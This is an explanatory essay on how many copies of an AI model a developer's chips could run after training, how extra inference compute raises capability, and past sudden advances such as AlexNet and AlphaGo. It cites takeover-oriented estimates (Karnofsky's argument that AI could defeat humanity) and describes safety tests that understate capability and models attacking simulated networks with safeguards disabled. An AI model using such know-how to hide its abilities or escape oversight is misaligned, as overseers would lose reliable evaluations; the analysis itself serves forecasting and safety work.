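A chip does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict a token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training also requires calculating how to adjust the parameters, which takes about another 4N FLOP. Each training token therefore takes about 6N FLOP, and training on D tokens takes about 6ND. Running the trained model requires only the prediction step, so each token it reads or writes takes about 2N FLOP.

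tokens the training compute could generate = 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The number of parameters cancels out. A model that is ten times larger costs ten times as much to train on the same text, but also ten times as much to run. If the same chips then spend as long running the model as they spent training it, the number of copies is:

copies running at once = 3D ÷ (length of the training run in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

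Suppose a developer spends 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, training a model on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The same chips could generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or 5.8 million per second. If each copy works at 10 tokens per second, the chips could run about 580,000 copies.

This assumes that the chips work as efficiently during inference as during training, and they usually don't. During training, the whole text is already available, so the chips can process many tokens at once. During inference, the model has to finish each token it writes before starting the next, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If the chips are only a fifth as efficient during inference, the number of copies falls to about 116,000.

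A "copy" here is one session of the model working on one task, and many sessions can share the same parameters in memory. The result is therefore much larger than the 1,250 copies for the imagined company with 10,000 chips, where each set of 8 chips counted as one copy. If that company had trained on 15 trillion tokens over its 100 days, it could run about 104,000 sessions at a fifth of the training efficiency, or about 83 per set of 8 chips.

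### Changing the assumptions

Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were in the first calculation.

| Change | Copies running at once |
|---|---|
| None (15 trillion tokens, 90 days, 10 tokens per second, equal efficiency) | 580,000 |
| Ten times as many parameters | 580,000 |
| 60 trillion training tokens | 2.3 million |
| A run of 180 days | 290,000 |
| 35 tokens per second per copy | 165,000 |
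| A fifth of the efficiency | 116,000 |

A longer training run lowers the count because it needs fewer chips for the same amount of training. Speed is partly the owner's choice, since the same chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens per second as roughly the slowest speed users will accept. At that speed and a fifth of the efficiency, the count is about 33,000.

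The one-fifth figure is a guess. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) assumes that inference uses between 5% and 30% of a chip's rated speed. If training uses a third of the rated speed, inference is between 15% and 90% as efficient as training, which gives 87,000 to 520,000 copies running at 10 tokens per second.

Larger training runs usually produce models that can run in more copies on the hardware used to train them. Under DeepMind's 2022 scaling rule, developers increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. A run with a hundred times the compute then trains a model ten times as large on ten times as many tokens, so its hardware can run ten times as many copies of the larger model.

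### Sparse models, long contexts and memory

Sparse models such as V3 use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters in both training and inference, so it still cancels out. But all the parameters must be in memory. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its one trillion parameters for each token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the full set takes up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips takes 0.87 milliseconds to read that much data, whether it is writing one token for a single user or one token for each of several hundred users. Operators therefore process many users' requests together.

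Each session also needs its own record of the text so far, which for Kimi K2.6 takes about 35 kilobytes per token. After storing the parameters, the rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory can hold records for about 370 million tokens. That is enough for 46,000 sessions of 8,000 tokens each, 2,900 sessions of 128,000 tokens, or 370 sessions of a million tokens.

Longer texts also take more computation per token. The 2N rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares a new token with those before it. By Epoch AI's formula, when the model reads a token after 128,000 others, attention takes about four times as much computation as everything the 2N rule covers.

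Epoch AI modelled how these limits combine across all the GB200 and newer GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, adjusting the model to match 111 tests on real hardware. If all those chips ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate about 20 billion tokens per second when answering requests of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for requests of 25,000 and 500 million for requests of 128,000. If the 116,000 copies in the worked example are handling requests of 8,000 tokens, the same hardware would support about 35,000 copies at 25,000 tokens and 2,900 at 128,000.

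That reduction is too severe for some agents (models that work through a task in many steps). Epoch AI assumed that the chips process the whole request from scratch before each 1,000-token answer, but an agent can keep its record from one step to the next. This saves computation, which matters because agents mostly reread what they have already seen, according to *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026). On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion. But the records fill memory, and the research firm SemiAnalysis reports that operators have to move parts of long records to slower memory.

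No single correction suits every agent, because agents' need for memory relative to computation varies greatly with the task and the model (*Heterogeneous Computing*, 2026). The best evidence comes from running real work on actual hardware. A benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can run at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt of power.

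### Training that already runs copies

The 3D formula applies to training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own practice attempts and is then trained on them. Generating a token takes 2N FLOP, and training on it takes 6N. If the model generates G tokens and is trained on all of them, this phase uses 8NG FLOP, enough to generate another 4G tokens. If it is trained on only half of them, the phase uses 5NG FLOP, enough to generate another 2.5G.

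Harvard's Kempner Institute says in *ML Efficiency* that most of the time in this kind of training goes to generating attempts rather than adjusting the model. The hardware is therefore already running many copies before training ends. If the chips spend 80% of this phase generating attempts, they can run only about 1.25 times as many copies once training ends as they ran on average during the phase. The main change is that the copies can move from practice problems to useful ones.

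The time spent generating attempts already includes the inefficiency of inference, so someone who knows how many tokens per second the chips produced in this phase can use that figure directly instead of guessing at a fifth.

### Why developers balance training against inference

A developer can often get the same performance by using more compute for training and less for inference, or the reverse. For example, it can train a smaller model on more text, which takes more training compute but reduces the compute needed for each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared several such techniques for Epoch AI and found that, as a rule of thumb, each one cuts training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

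More recent reasoning models roughly fit the rule. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the AI safety group MIRI, compares scores on a difficult science test at two levels of training compute. With a tenth of the compute, a model needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score.

Ege Erdil worked out what follows for budgets in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024). Suppose a developer spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If it multiplies training by ten and divides inference by ten, users get the same performance for 20 units instead of 101. Savings of this kind are available until the two amounts are about equal. More generally, if β orders of magnitude of extra training compute save α orders of magnitude of inference compute, the cheapest plan is:

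share of compute spent on training = α ÷ (α + β)

If a tenfold increase in training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold, β is 1 and α is 2, so two thirds of the compute should go to training. The split becomes very uneven only if the exchange rate is far from one to one.

OpenAI's figures at the time fitted this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said the company generated about 100 billion tokens per day, or 36 trillion per year. Models of the period trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, so the 3D rule gives 30 trillion. Erdil cautioned that developers cannot predict demand perfectly, and that inference could still dominate once they have used up the known ways of making it cheaper.

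The inference overhang is limited when developers use similar amounts of compute to train and run a model. If a model takes as much compute to run over its lifetime as it took to train, and customers use it for a year after a 90-day training run, the training chips could run about four times as many copies as customers use on average (365 ÷ 90). The developer also has other chips that already serve customers. If OpenAI still uses half its fleet for customers and less than a quarter for final training runs, the end of a run frees enough chips for at most 50% more copies.

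The same trade-off increases the raw number of copies. In Villalobos and Atkinson's comparison, training a smaller model on more text can cut inference costs by up to a factor of about 5, for about 16 times the training compute. The number of training tokens then rises about 80-fold. The number of copies the training hardware can run rises by the same factor, partly because that hardware is about 16 times larger.

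### Growth in the capacity to run agents

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li takes the measure of capacity from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), which counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Newer chips have improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic, which suits agents with long records. Epoch AI expects growth to slow. In May it had estimated that inference capacity for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year.

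At a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, a 50% increase in copies equals only about three months of ordinary growth. If OpenAI gave up all research and used the other half of its fleet to run copies, their number would double, which equals only five to six months of growth.

A developer can also install a new model on the chips that already serve its customers, which takes far less time than building a data center and improves every copy at once. This changes little if the previous model was nearly as good, as AI Impacts argued about easy copying. But if the new model can do whole jobs that the old one could not, the developer gains a large AI workforce almost as soon as training ends, without needing any idle chips.

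### Published estimates

The best-known estimate, which is also among the largest, comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) by Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy. He argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. At 10 tokens per second, 300 million copies would generate about 9.5×10^16 tokens in a year. By the 3D rule, that corresponds to training on about 3×10^16 tokens, 2,000 times as many as in the worked example. Karnofsky's figure is so high because he expected human-level AI to need a far larger training run than any so far.

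Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a smaller estimate for a 2030 model in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023). He thought its developer would have enough compute for 1.8 million years of human work, with a range of 0.4 million to 10 million. Copies working at five times human speed could finish that work in 2.4 months.

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of takeoff (2023) tracks the growth of the world's computing hardware, not just the chips from one training run, and accounts for each copy needing less compute as algorithms improve. Readers discussing a summary of the model on Astral Codex Ten (2023) mentioned 100 million AIs, and one pointed out that this would be a huge number in a single field but much less impressive across the whole economy.

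*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes a leading company running 200,000 copies of its best model in March 2027. In the scenario, they are together equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times normal speed.

Epoch AI based its calculation on existing hardware. In October 2025, it estimated that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for inference and that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens per day. It concluded that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks GPT-5 could do, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million.

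A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a forecast for the whole industry. They estimated the number of chips that manufacturers could make from the high-bandwidth memory expected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied it by the number of agents each chip could run. With the best models of late 2026, those agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek's cheaper V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, enough to work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

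| Estimate | Hardware counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | The compute that trained the first human-level AI | Several hundred million copies for a year |
| Steinhardt | One developer's compute in 2030 | 1.8 million years of human work |
| *AI 2027* | One imagined company in March 2027 | 200,000 copies |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 | 7 million workers |
| Li and Bye | The world's production of AI chips, 2025 through 2027 | 140 million to 700 million workers |

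These figures differ less than they seem to, because they count different hardware and use different units. An agent that never stops works 168 hours per week, 4.2 times as long as an employee on a 40-hour week. Li and Bye's 140 million to 700 million employees are therefore equivalent to about 33 million to 170 million such agents. Their comparison doesn't account for the quality of the work.

### From copies to useful work

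Epoch AI converted tokens into human work in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words per minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8 per second. By this measure, a copy generating 10 tokens per second thinks slightly faster than a person. The 116,000 copies in the worked example generate about 100 billion tokens in 24 hours, equal to the daily output of about 420,000 workers.

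The other conversion uses results from METR, a group that tests AI systems. On programming tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and one million tokens. At 10 tokens per second, one copy would take 3 to 28 hours to finish such a task. The same 116,000 copies would then do the work of only 12,500 to 125,000 people. This conversion is the better guide to programming because it is based on finished tasks, though newer models may use fewer or more tokens for the same work.

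A developer who wanted faster results could run a tenth as many copies at 100 tokens per second, and each would finish such a task in 17 minutes to 3 hours. Very fast copies use the chips less efficiently, because fewer copies share each reading of the parameters.

Mistakes reduce the total further. If a model fails at three tasks in ten and the failures are obvious, its owner loses about 30% of the output. If the failures are hard to spot, someone has to check all of the output.

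Suppose checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it. Checking the output of 125,000 workers would then take 12,500 people working full time. By Epoch AI's rough count in 2025, all the frontier AI companies together had about 10,000 employees, too few to keep up even if they did nothing else. Computers can do most of the checking for some work, such as formal proofs and programs with thorough tests, so human supervision is likely to limit open-ended research more than programming or mathematics.

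Customers also want the same chips. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand at current prices was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second and growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. Li and Bye worry instead that demand will fall short of supply. If only a fifth of the chips in their forecast served paying customers at current prices, developers would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year, but the recent trend in revenue points to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Demand could catch up if prices fell, since customers would give cheaper agents more work. A glut would leave far more chips available for running copies than today's market does.

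For now, a developer that wants more copies for its own research has to take chips from customers or experiments. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson, 2026) measures one such use of chips by valuing researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay. If that use kept doubling every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, so OpenAI's researchers will soon have to slow the growth in their use, find cheaper models or take a noticeable share of the company's chips from its customers.

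## How extra computing at the time of use changes the picture

Any estimate of how many copies of a model a set of chips can run assumes a typical amount of computing per task. A developer can also let a model use far more on a single task, which often lets it succeed where it would otherwise fail. Researchers call this extra computing inference-time compute, or test-time compute. It affects overhang claims in two opposite ways. If the first system that can do an important job needs enormous compute each time, its owner can run only a few copies, which makes the jump in capability less abrupt. But if an existing model can do harder work as soon as someone gives it more compute, part of the next jump is already available.

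### Longer reasoning, more attempts and teams

The simplest way to use more compute is to let a model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps, checks them and tries another approach when it finds a mistake, and each token it writes takes compute. When OpenAI released o1, it published two charts showing that the model's scores on a hard mathematics test rose with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used for each answer. OpenAI's o3, which followed in December 2024, could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model (Toby Ord, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, 2025).

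A model can also try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem one time in 20 has a 51% chance of solving it at least once in 14 attempts, and a 99% chance in 90. The extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer, which is much easier when the answers are computer programs than when they are medical advice.

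In a team of agents, one copy of a model divides a job among other copies, which can work at the same time and check each other's results. A team can finish sooner than a single copy if the parts of the job don't depend on each other. If they do, a single long attempt may be better. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting a token budget among several separate attempts worked best for answering questions and worst for tasks such as repairing software, where the model builds on its earlier steps.

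### What the curves look like

McFadyen and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. For *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI gave seven models different token budgets on simulated computer networks. Performance rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

score = a + b × log10(tokens)

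Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore adds about the same amount, b, to the score. For example, if b were 10 points and a model scored 40% at $1 per task, it would score 50% at $10 and 60% at $100. In AISI's tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the curve had not levelled off.

Other kinds of work give very different curves. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budgets of six models from 2025 and 2026 above the levels testers normally use. The last column of the table shows the models' average gains in points per tenfold increase in budget, because the budgets rose by different factors.

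| Test | Token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

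The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the budget rose by only about a third, and models were still improving almost as fast as on FrontierMath. On HealthBench, 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

These gains are uncertain because they varied widely between models and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The researchers also gave a model credit if any of its submitted answers was right, even when it had no way to identify the right one, so someone using the model for real work would usually see a smaller benefit. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when they did not.

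MIRI found that scores eventually level off as models use more tokens, in every group of models it examined, old and new. But newer models could usually use more tokens before that happened, and they gain more from the same increase in tokens. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled human. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Frontier progress over the past year looked about 60% faster when AISI measured it at the higher budget.

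### When the first capable system is expensive

Ord first set out his analysis in February 2025, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, and published a fuller version that October. He considers what would happen if pre-trained models stopped getting much better and developers made further progress by using more compute per task. If a new system uses 100 times as much compute per task, the chips that trained it can run only 1% as many copies when it is finished. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Governments could then see demonstrations, and safety researchers could study the systems, before the systems had much effect on the economy.

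The 116,000 copies in the earlier worked example generate about 100 billion tokens per day. Suppose the same chips run a new model that can do jobs that take a person a working week. If each job takes a million tokens, the chips finish 700,000 jobs per week and so do the work of 700,000 people. If each job takes 100 million tokens, they do the work of only 7,000. The work may also be slow. A single copy writing 100 million tokens at 10 per second would take almost four months, so to finish sooner its owner would need to run it faster or divide the job among several copies.

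In practice, developers have kept improving the models themselves. AISI found that each new generation did better than the last at the same token budget. Only the part of an advance that comes from extra compute per task reduces the number of copies, so the real effect should be smaller than in Ord's example.

Developers might also find a way to avoid the extra computing. They could use distillation to train a less compute-intensive model on the answers a system produces with the extra computing, then let the new model reason at length and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It searched through many possible continuations to find good moves, and DeepMind trained its neural network to choose those moves directly. After 40 days of training, its Elo rating was 5,185 with the search, far above any human player, and 3,055 without it, which is a professional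 level.

If this worked for language models, the first system would be rare and expensive, but a cheap successor might follow quickly. Ord was unsure that it would work, and in October 2025 he had not seen any company succeed. MIRI thinks the conditions are now in place because models have become so cheap to run, but it cannot tell from its data whether developers are doing this.

### When an existing model can do more

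Ord also gives an example in which a small model, trained with 10^24 FLOP, matches one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Gains like this would weaken laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate.

MIRI's exchange rate of 14 times as many tokens for a tenth of the training compute gives a figure in the same general range, about 2,700 times as many tokens (14^3) for a thousandth of the training compute. But the small model's scores would probably level off before it used that many tokens. MIRI's analysis also compares two OpenAI models released on the same day. The larger model, trained with nine times as much compute, gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming test. The smaller model gained more on some easier tests.

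Smaller increases in compute can still release a lot of capability. AISI estimates that the best models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the token budget rises from 2.5 million to 50 million. At the lower budget, horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, so this sevenfold gain equals about 13 months of progress at that rate, and a user can get it the same day by changing a setting. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the cost of a task would rise from $5 to $100.

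Raising the limit lets the developer get harder work done, but it can reduce the total amount of work done across a whole fleet. If every task used its full budget, the chips in the worked example could attempt 40,000 tasks per day at the lower limit, each equal to 2 hours of human work, or 2,000 tasks at the higher limit, each equal to 14 hours. The daily total would fall from 80,000 hours of human work to 28,000.

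High costs per task therefore matter most for forecasts about jobs or the pace of research, which depend on how many copies can work at once. They offer much less protection against someone who needs to succeed only once. Ord makes this point about biological and chemical weapons, where a person looking for dangerous information could spend heavily on a few questions without paying for many copies.

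### How quickly the price falls

Suppose a new system costs F times as much as it would need to for widespread use, and the price of its level of performance falls by a factor of r each year. The delay is:

years until widespread use = log(F) ÷ log(r)

Estimates of r differ greatly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the price of running each model on a test by multiplying the tokens it used by the price per token. Among the best-value models, the price of achieving a given score on science and mathematics tests fell five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to late 2025. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest science scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

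Epoch AI found that the price per token fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, including 40-fold for matching GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions. This measure can exaggerate progress because newer models often use more tokens. MIRI avoided this problem by estimating the full cost of running a broad collection of tests, and found a median fall of 73-fold a year. The weighted average is 27-fold after excluding the score level that o1's unusually high price distorted most.

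| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Delay if F is 100 | Delay if F is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest science scores | 1.7-fold | 8.7 years | 13 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 2.9 years | 3 to 4.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest science scores | 31-fold | 1.3 years | 2 years |
| MIRI, median | 73-fold | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

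The rates for high scores are the better guide to a new frontier system, so a hundredfold cost disadvantage would probably last one to three years. That would give a government useful time to draft a law, but it is short compared with the time it takes to build a power plant.

A lower price does not always mean more copies, because companies may be accepting smaller profits, which frees no chips. Gundlach and colleagues isolated the effect of better algorithms by looking only at models that anyone can download and run, and by removing the effect of cheaper hardware. They found a threefold gain per year. If the world's capacity to run agents also keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the possible number of copies will grow about 14-fold a year. The industry would then make up for a hundredfold reduction in copies in about 21 months, or somewhat longer if hardware growth slows.

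The best available performance can remain expensive even as older levels of performance become cheap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running the tests had stayed the same or risen, because people were using larger models that reasoned for longer. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asks whether the same is true of agents that take on longer tasks, and suspects that their costs may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks. This is disputed, since in METR's tests the longest tasks that each new leading model can handle have not become more expensive relative to paying a person to do them.

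### Gains from prompts, tools and fine-tuning

People also keep finding better ways to use a finished model. They can write better instructions, connect it to a search engine, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on selected examples. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured these improvements by asking how much more training compute would have produced the same result:

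compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

The gain is C′/C, where C is the compute that trained the original model and C′ is the compute needed to match the improved model without the new technique. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. A gain of 5 equals about one year of growth in the leading models' training compute, and a gain of 20 equals almost two years. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

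| Technique | Gain on the tests it helped | Extra training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking a model to think step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Organising copies of a model into an agent that plans and learns from mistakes | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Training a checker to choose the best of 100 answers | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

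The first technique improved capability without using more inference-time compute, so it did not reduce the number of copies that could run. The other three did need more. All the figures are imprecise. Davidson and colleagues calculated them from other researchers' published results, and most are minimums for one kind of test. OpenAI's method for training models to follow instructions had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. Multiplying such figures together would greatly overstate the total.

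Developers now build tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models, so those gains are no longer untapped. Newer measurements show that simple changes can still improve results. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers after the first, and had them summarise their earlier work when it became too long to keep in full. On five tests, the extra submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 points. The researchers did not tailor tools to each test, so a user who did might get more from the same models.

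### What a safety test can miss

A safety test measures a model with particular tools and a limited number of tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first, and a model that runs out of tokens looks the same as one that lacks the ability. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's set of short cybersecurity problems needed at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

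The same model may do better next year without any change to its parameters. Suppose a tester spends $10 on each attempt, and a year later someone else spends $100. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing by then, the second person can give the model 15 times as many tokens. That person may also have better instructions and tools. If the scores were still rising when the original test ended, the result was only a lower bound on what the model can do.

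Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep a "safety buffer" by introducing protections before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to predict their performance at high budgets from runs at lower ones. But nobody knows how large the buffer should be for techniques that don't exist yet, and predictions from low-budget runs may miss tasks that a model can solve only after a very long attempt.

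AISI's latest results show that long attempts have become cheap. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports testing OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. Both cost roughly $10 per hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

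At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, $429 would pay a security expert for about four hours. The first model in the test that could do the task was therefore already cheap to run, so high running costs did almost nothing to lessen the impact of this advance. However, the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their cybersecurity safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

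A budget limit could easily have changed the result. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but about half would have counted as failures if each run had been stopped at $168. Its fastest run cost about $50, so a $20 limit would probably have hidden the ability completely.

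## Checking the idea against sudden advances in AI's past

Several advances in AI surprised most people who followed the field, and unused capacity could explain each of them. Four questions help test that explanation in each case: what unused capacity had built up, how long it had been available, what brought it into use, and how far the result departed from the earlier trend. Capacity becomes available only when its last essential part does. If a method from the 1980s needs chips from 2008 and data from 2010, nobody could have used it before 2010.

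### AlexNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest for programs that name what a photograph shows. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the photographs in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%, while the next-best team mislabelled about 26%.

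Researchers had used neural networks to read images since the 1980s. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a much larger one on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were made for computer games.

Someone could probably have built AlexNet about two years earlier. Nvidia had made its graphics chips easy to program for non-graphics work in 2007. Its best gaming card of 2008 had almost 60% of the GTX 580's speed and a third of the memory of the version the Toronto team used, so six of the older cards would have had enough memory and, on paper, more than enough speed. But the contest's training photographs became available only in 2010. AlexNet also relied on two training techniques published in 2010 and 2012, though it might have beaten its rivals without the later one. So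 although the central idea was more than 20 years old by 2012, everything needed to make it work had probably been available for only about two years.

AI Impacts measured how far AlexNet departed from the earlier trend on three scales, because nobody knows which scale suits error rates best. AlexNet arrived three years early if the error rate falls linearly, four years early if its logarithm falls linearly, and six years early if its reciprocal grows linearly. All three figures are weak because the earlier trend is based on only two contests.

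After 2012, the contest's winning error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. AlexNet had cut the previous year's error by 36%, and the next three winners cut it by a further 29%, 43% and 46% each year. AlexNet therefore looks more like the start of a faster trend than a single leap, as other teams adopted the method and built larger networks.

### AlphaGo

In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion by five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional without a handicap on a full-sized board. AlphaGo also used far more hardware than its predecessors. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* (computer-go.info) notes that programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in its October match. It also had 176 graphics chips.

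DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo gives Elo ratings for AlphaGo on several machines and for Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, so readers can separate the effect of the hardware from that of the method. On this scale, a difference of 230 points is roughly one amateur rank.

| Program | Processors | Graphics chips | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | None | About 1,930 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | About 2,180 |
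| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |

With a single graphics chip, AlphaGo was only about one rank stronger than Crazy Stone. Seven more chips added three ranks, and the rest of the cluster added about one. Most of the jump therefore needed only one well-equipped machine, which many research groups could have afforded. But Crazy Stone could not have gained three ranks from the same chips, because it had no neural networks to run on them. DeepMind's method and the hardware each added much more strength when combined with the other.

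The other parts of the stock were a search method that Go programs had used since 2006 and about 160,000 recorded games from an online Go server. AlexNet had shown in 2012 that large image-recognition networks worked well, and such networks can also process a Go board. Counting from AlexNet, the stock was about three years old. Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, then supplied the money, and training took several weeks on about 50 graphics chips.

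Before AlphaGo, Go programs had been gaining very roughly one rank a year. AlphaGo was about four years ahead of that trend when running on one machine, and a little over five years ahead on the full cluster. Anyone who had accounted for a large company entering a field of small teams would have expected part of this gain.

Progress stayed fast after the first match. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, was rated 5,185, a gain of about 2,000 points in two years. The best human player, Ke Jie, was rated about 3,700, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). AlphaGo Zero needed no records of human games and combined two neural networks into one. It played on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips, so this second gain came from better training, not from a larger machine during play.

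### Chess, where progress stayed smooth

Chess had a stock at least as large as the one in Go, since better software could have brought champion-level play to ordinary computers of the mid-1990s. Yet AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating rose in a nearly straight line for decades. It found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and only a minor one equal to about four. Programmers used the stock gradually, through thousands of small improvements.

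DeepMind later applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, using 5,000 of Google's chips to generate practice games. The resulting program, AlphaZero, played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. That is a lead of only about 50 Elo points, whereas neural networks had raised the best rating in Go by more than 1,000 points in their first public match. Chess programmers had spent decades writing rules for judging a position, which left little for a neural network to add, but nobody had managed to write good rules of that kind for Go. A new method and a large supply of chips therefore caused a large jump only where earlier methods had left an important part of the problem unsolved.

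Smooth curves can mislead too. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* describes how researchers' choices of what to work on can produce intermediate results that smooth a benchmark's curve. A discussion of that argument raises doubts that this would make the last steps before AGI less sudden. It also notes that a benchmark soon stops tracking the wider field. ImageNet, for instance, followed the general progress of neural networks for only a few years.

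### Accumulated text and the GPT models

By 2019 people had been putting text online for decades, and the non-profit Common Crawl had been archiving web pages since 2008. That year OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text, or about 10 billion tokens. In 2020 it trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly from Common Crawl. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write short programs after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without separate training for any of these tasks.

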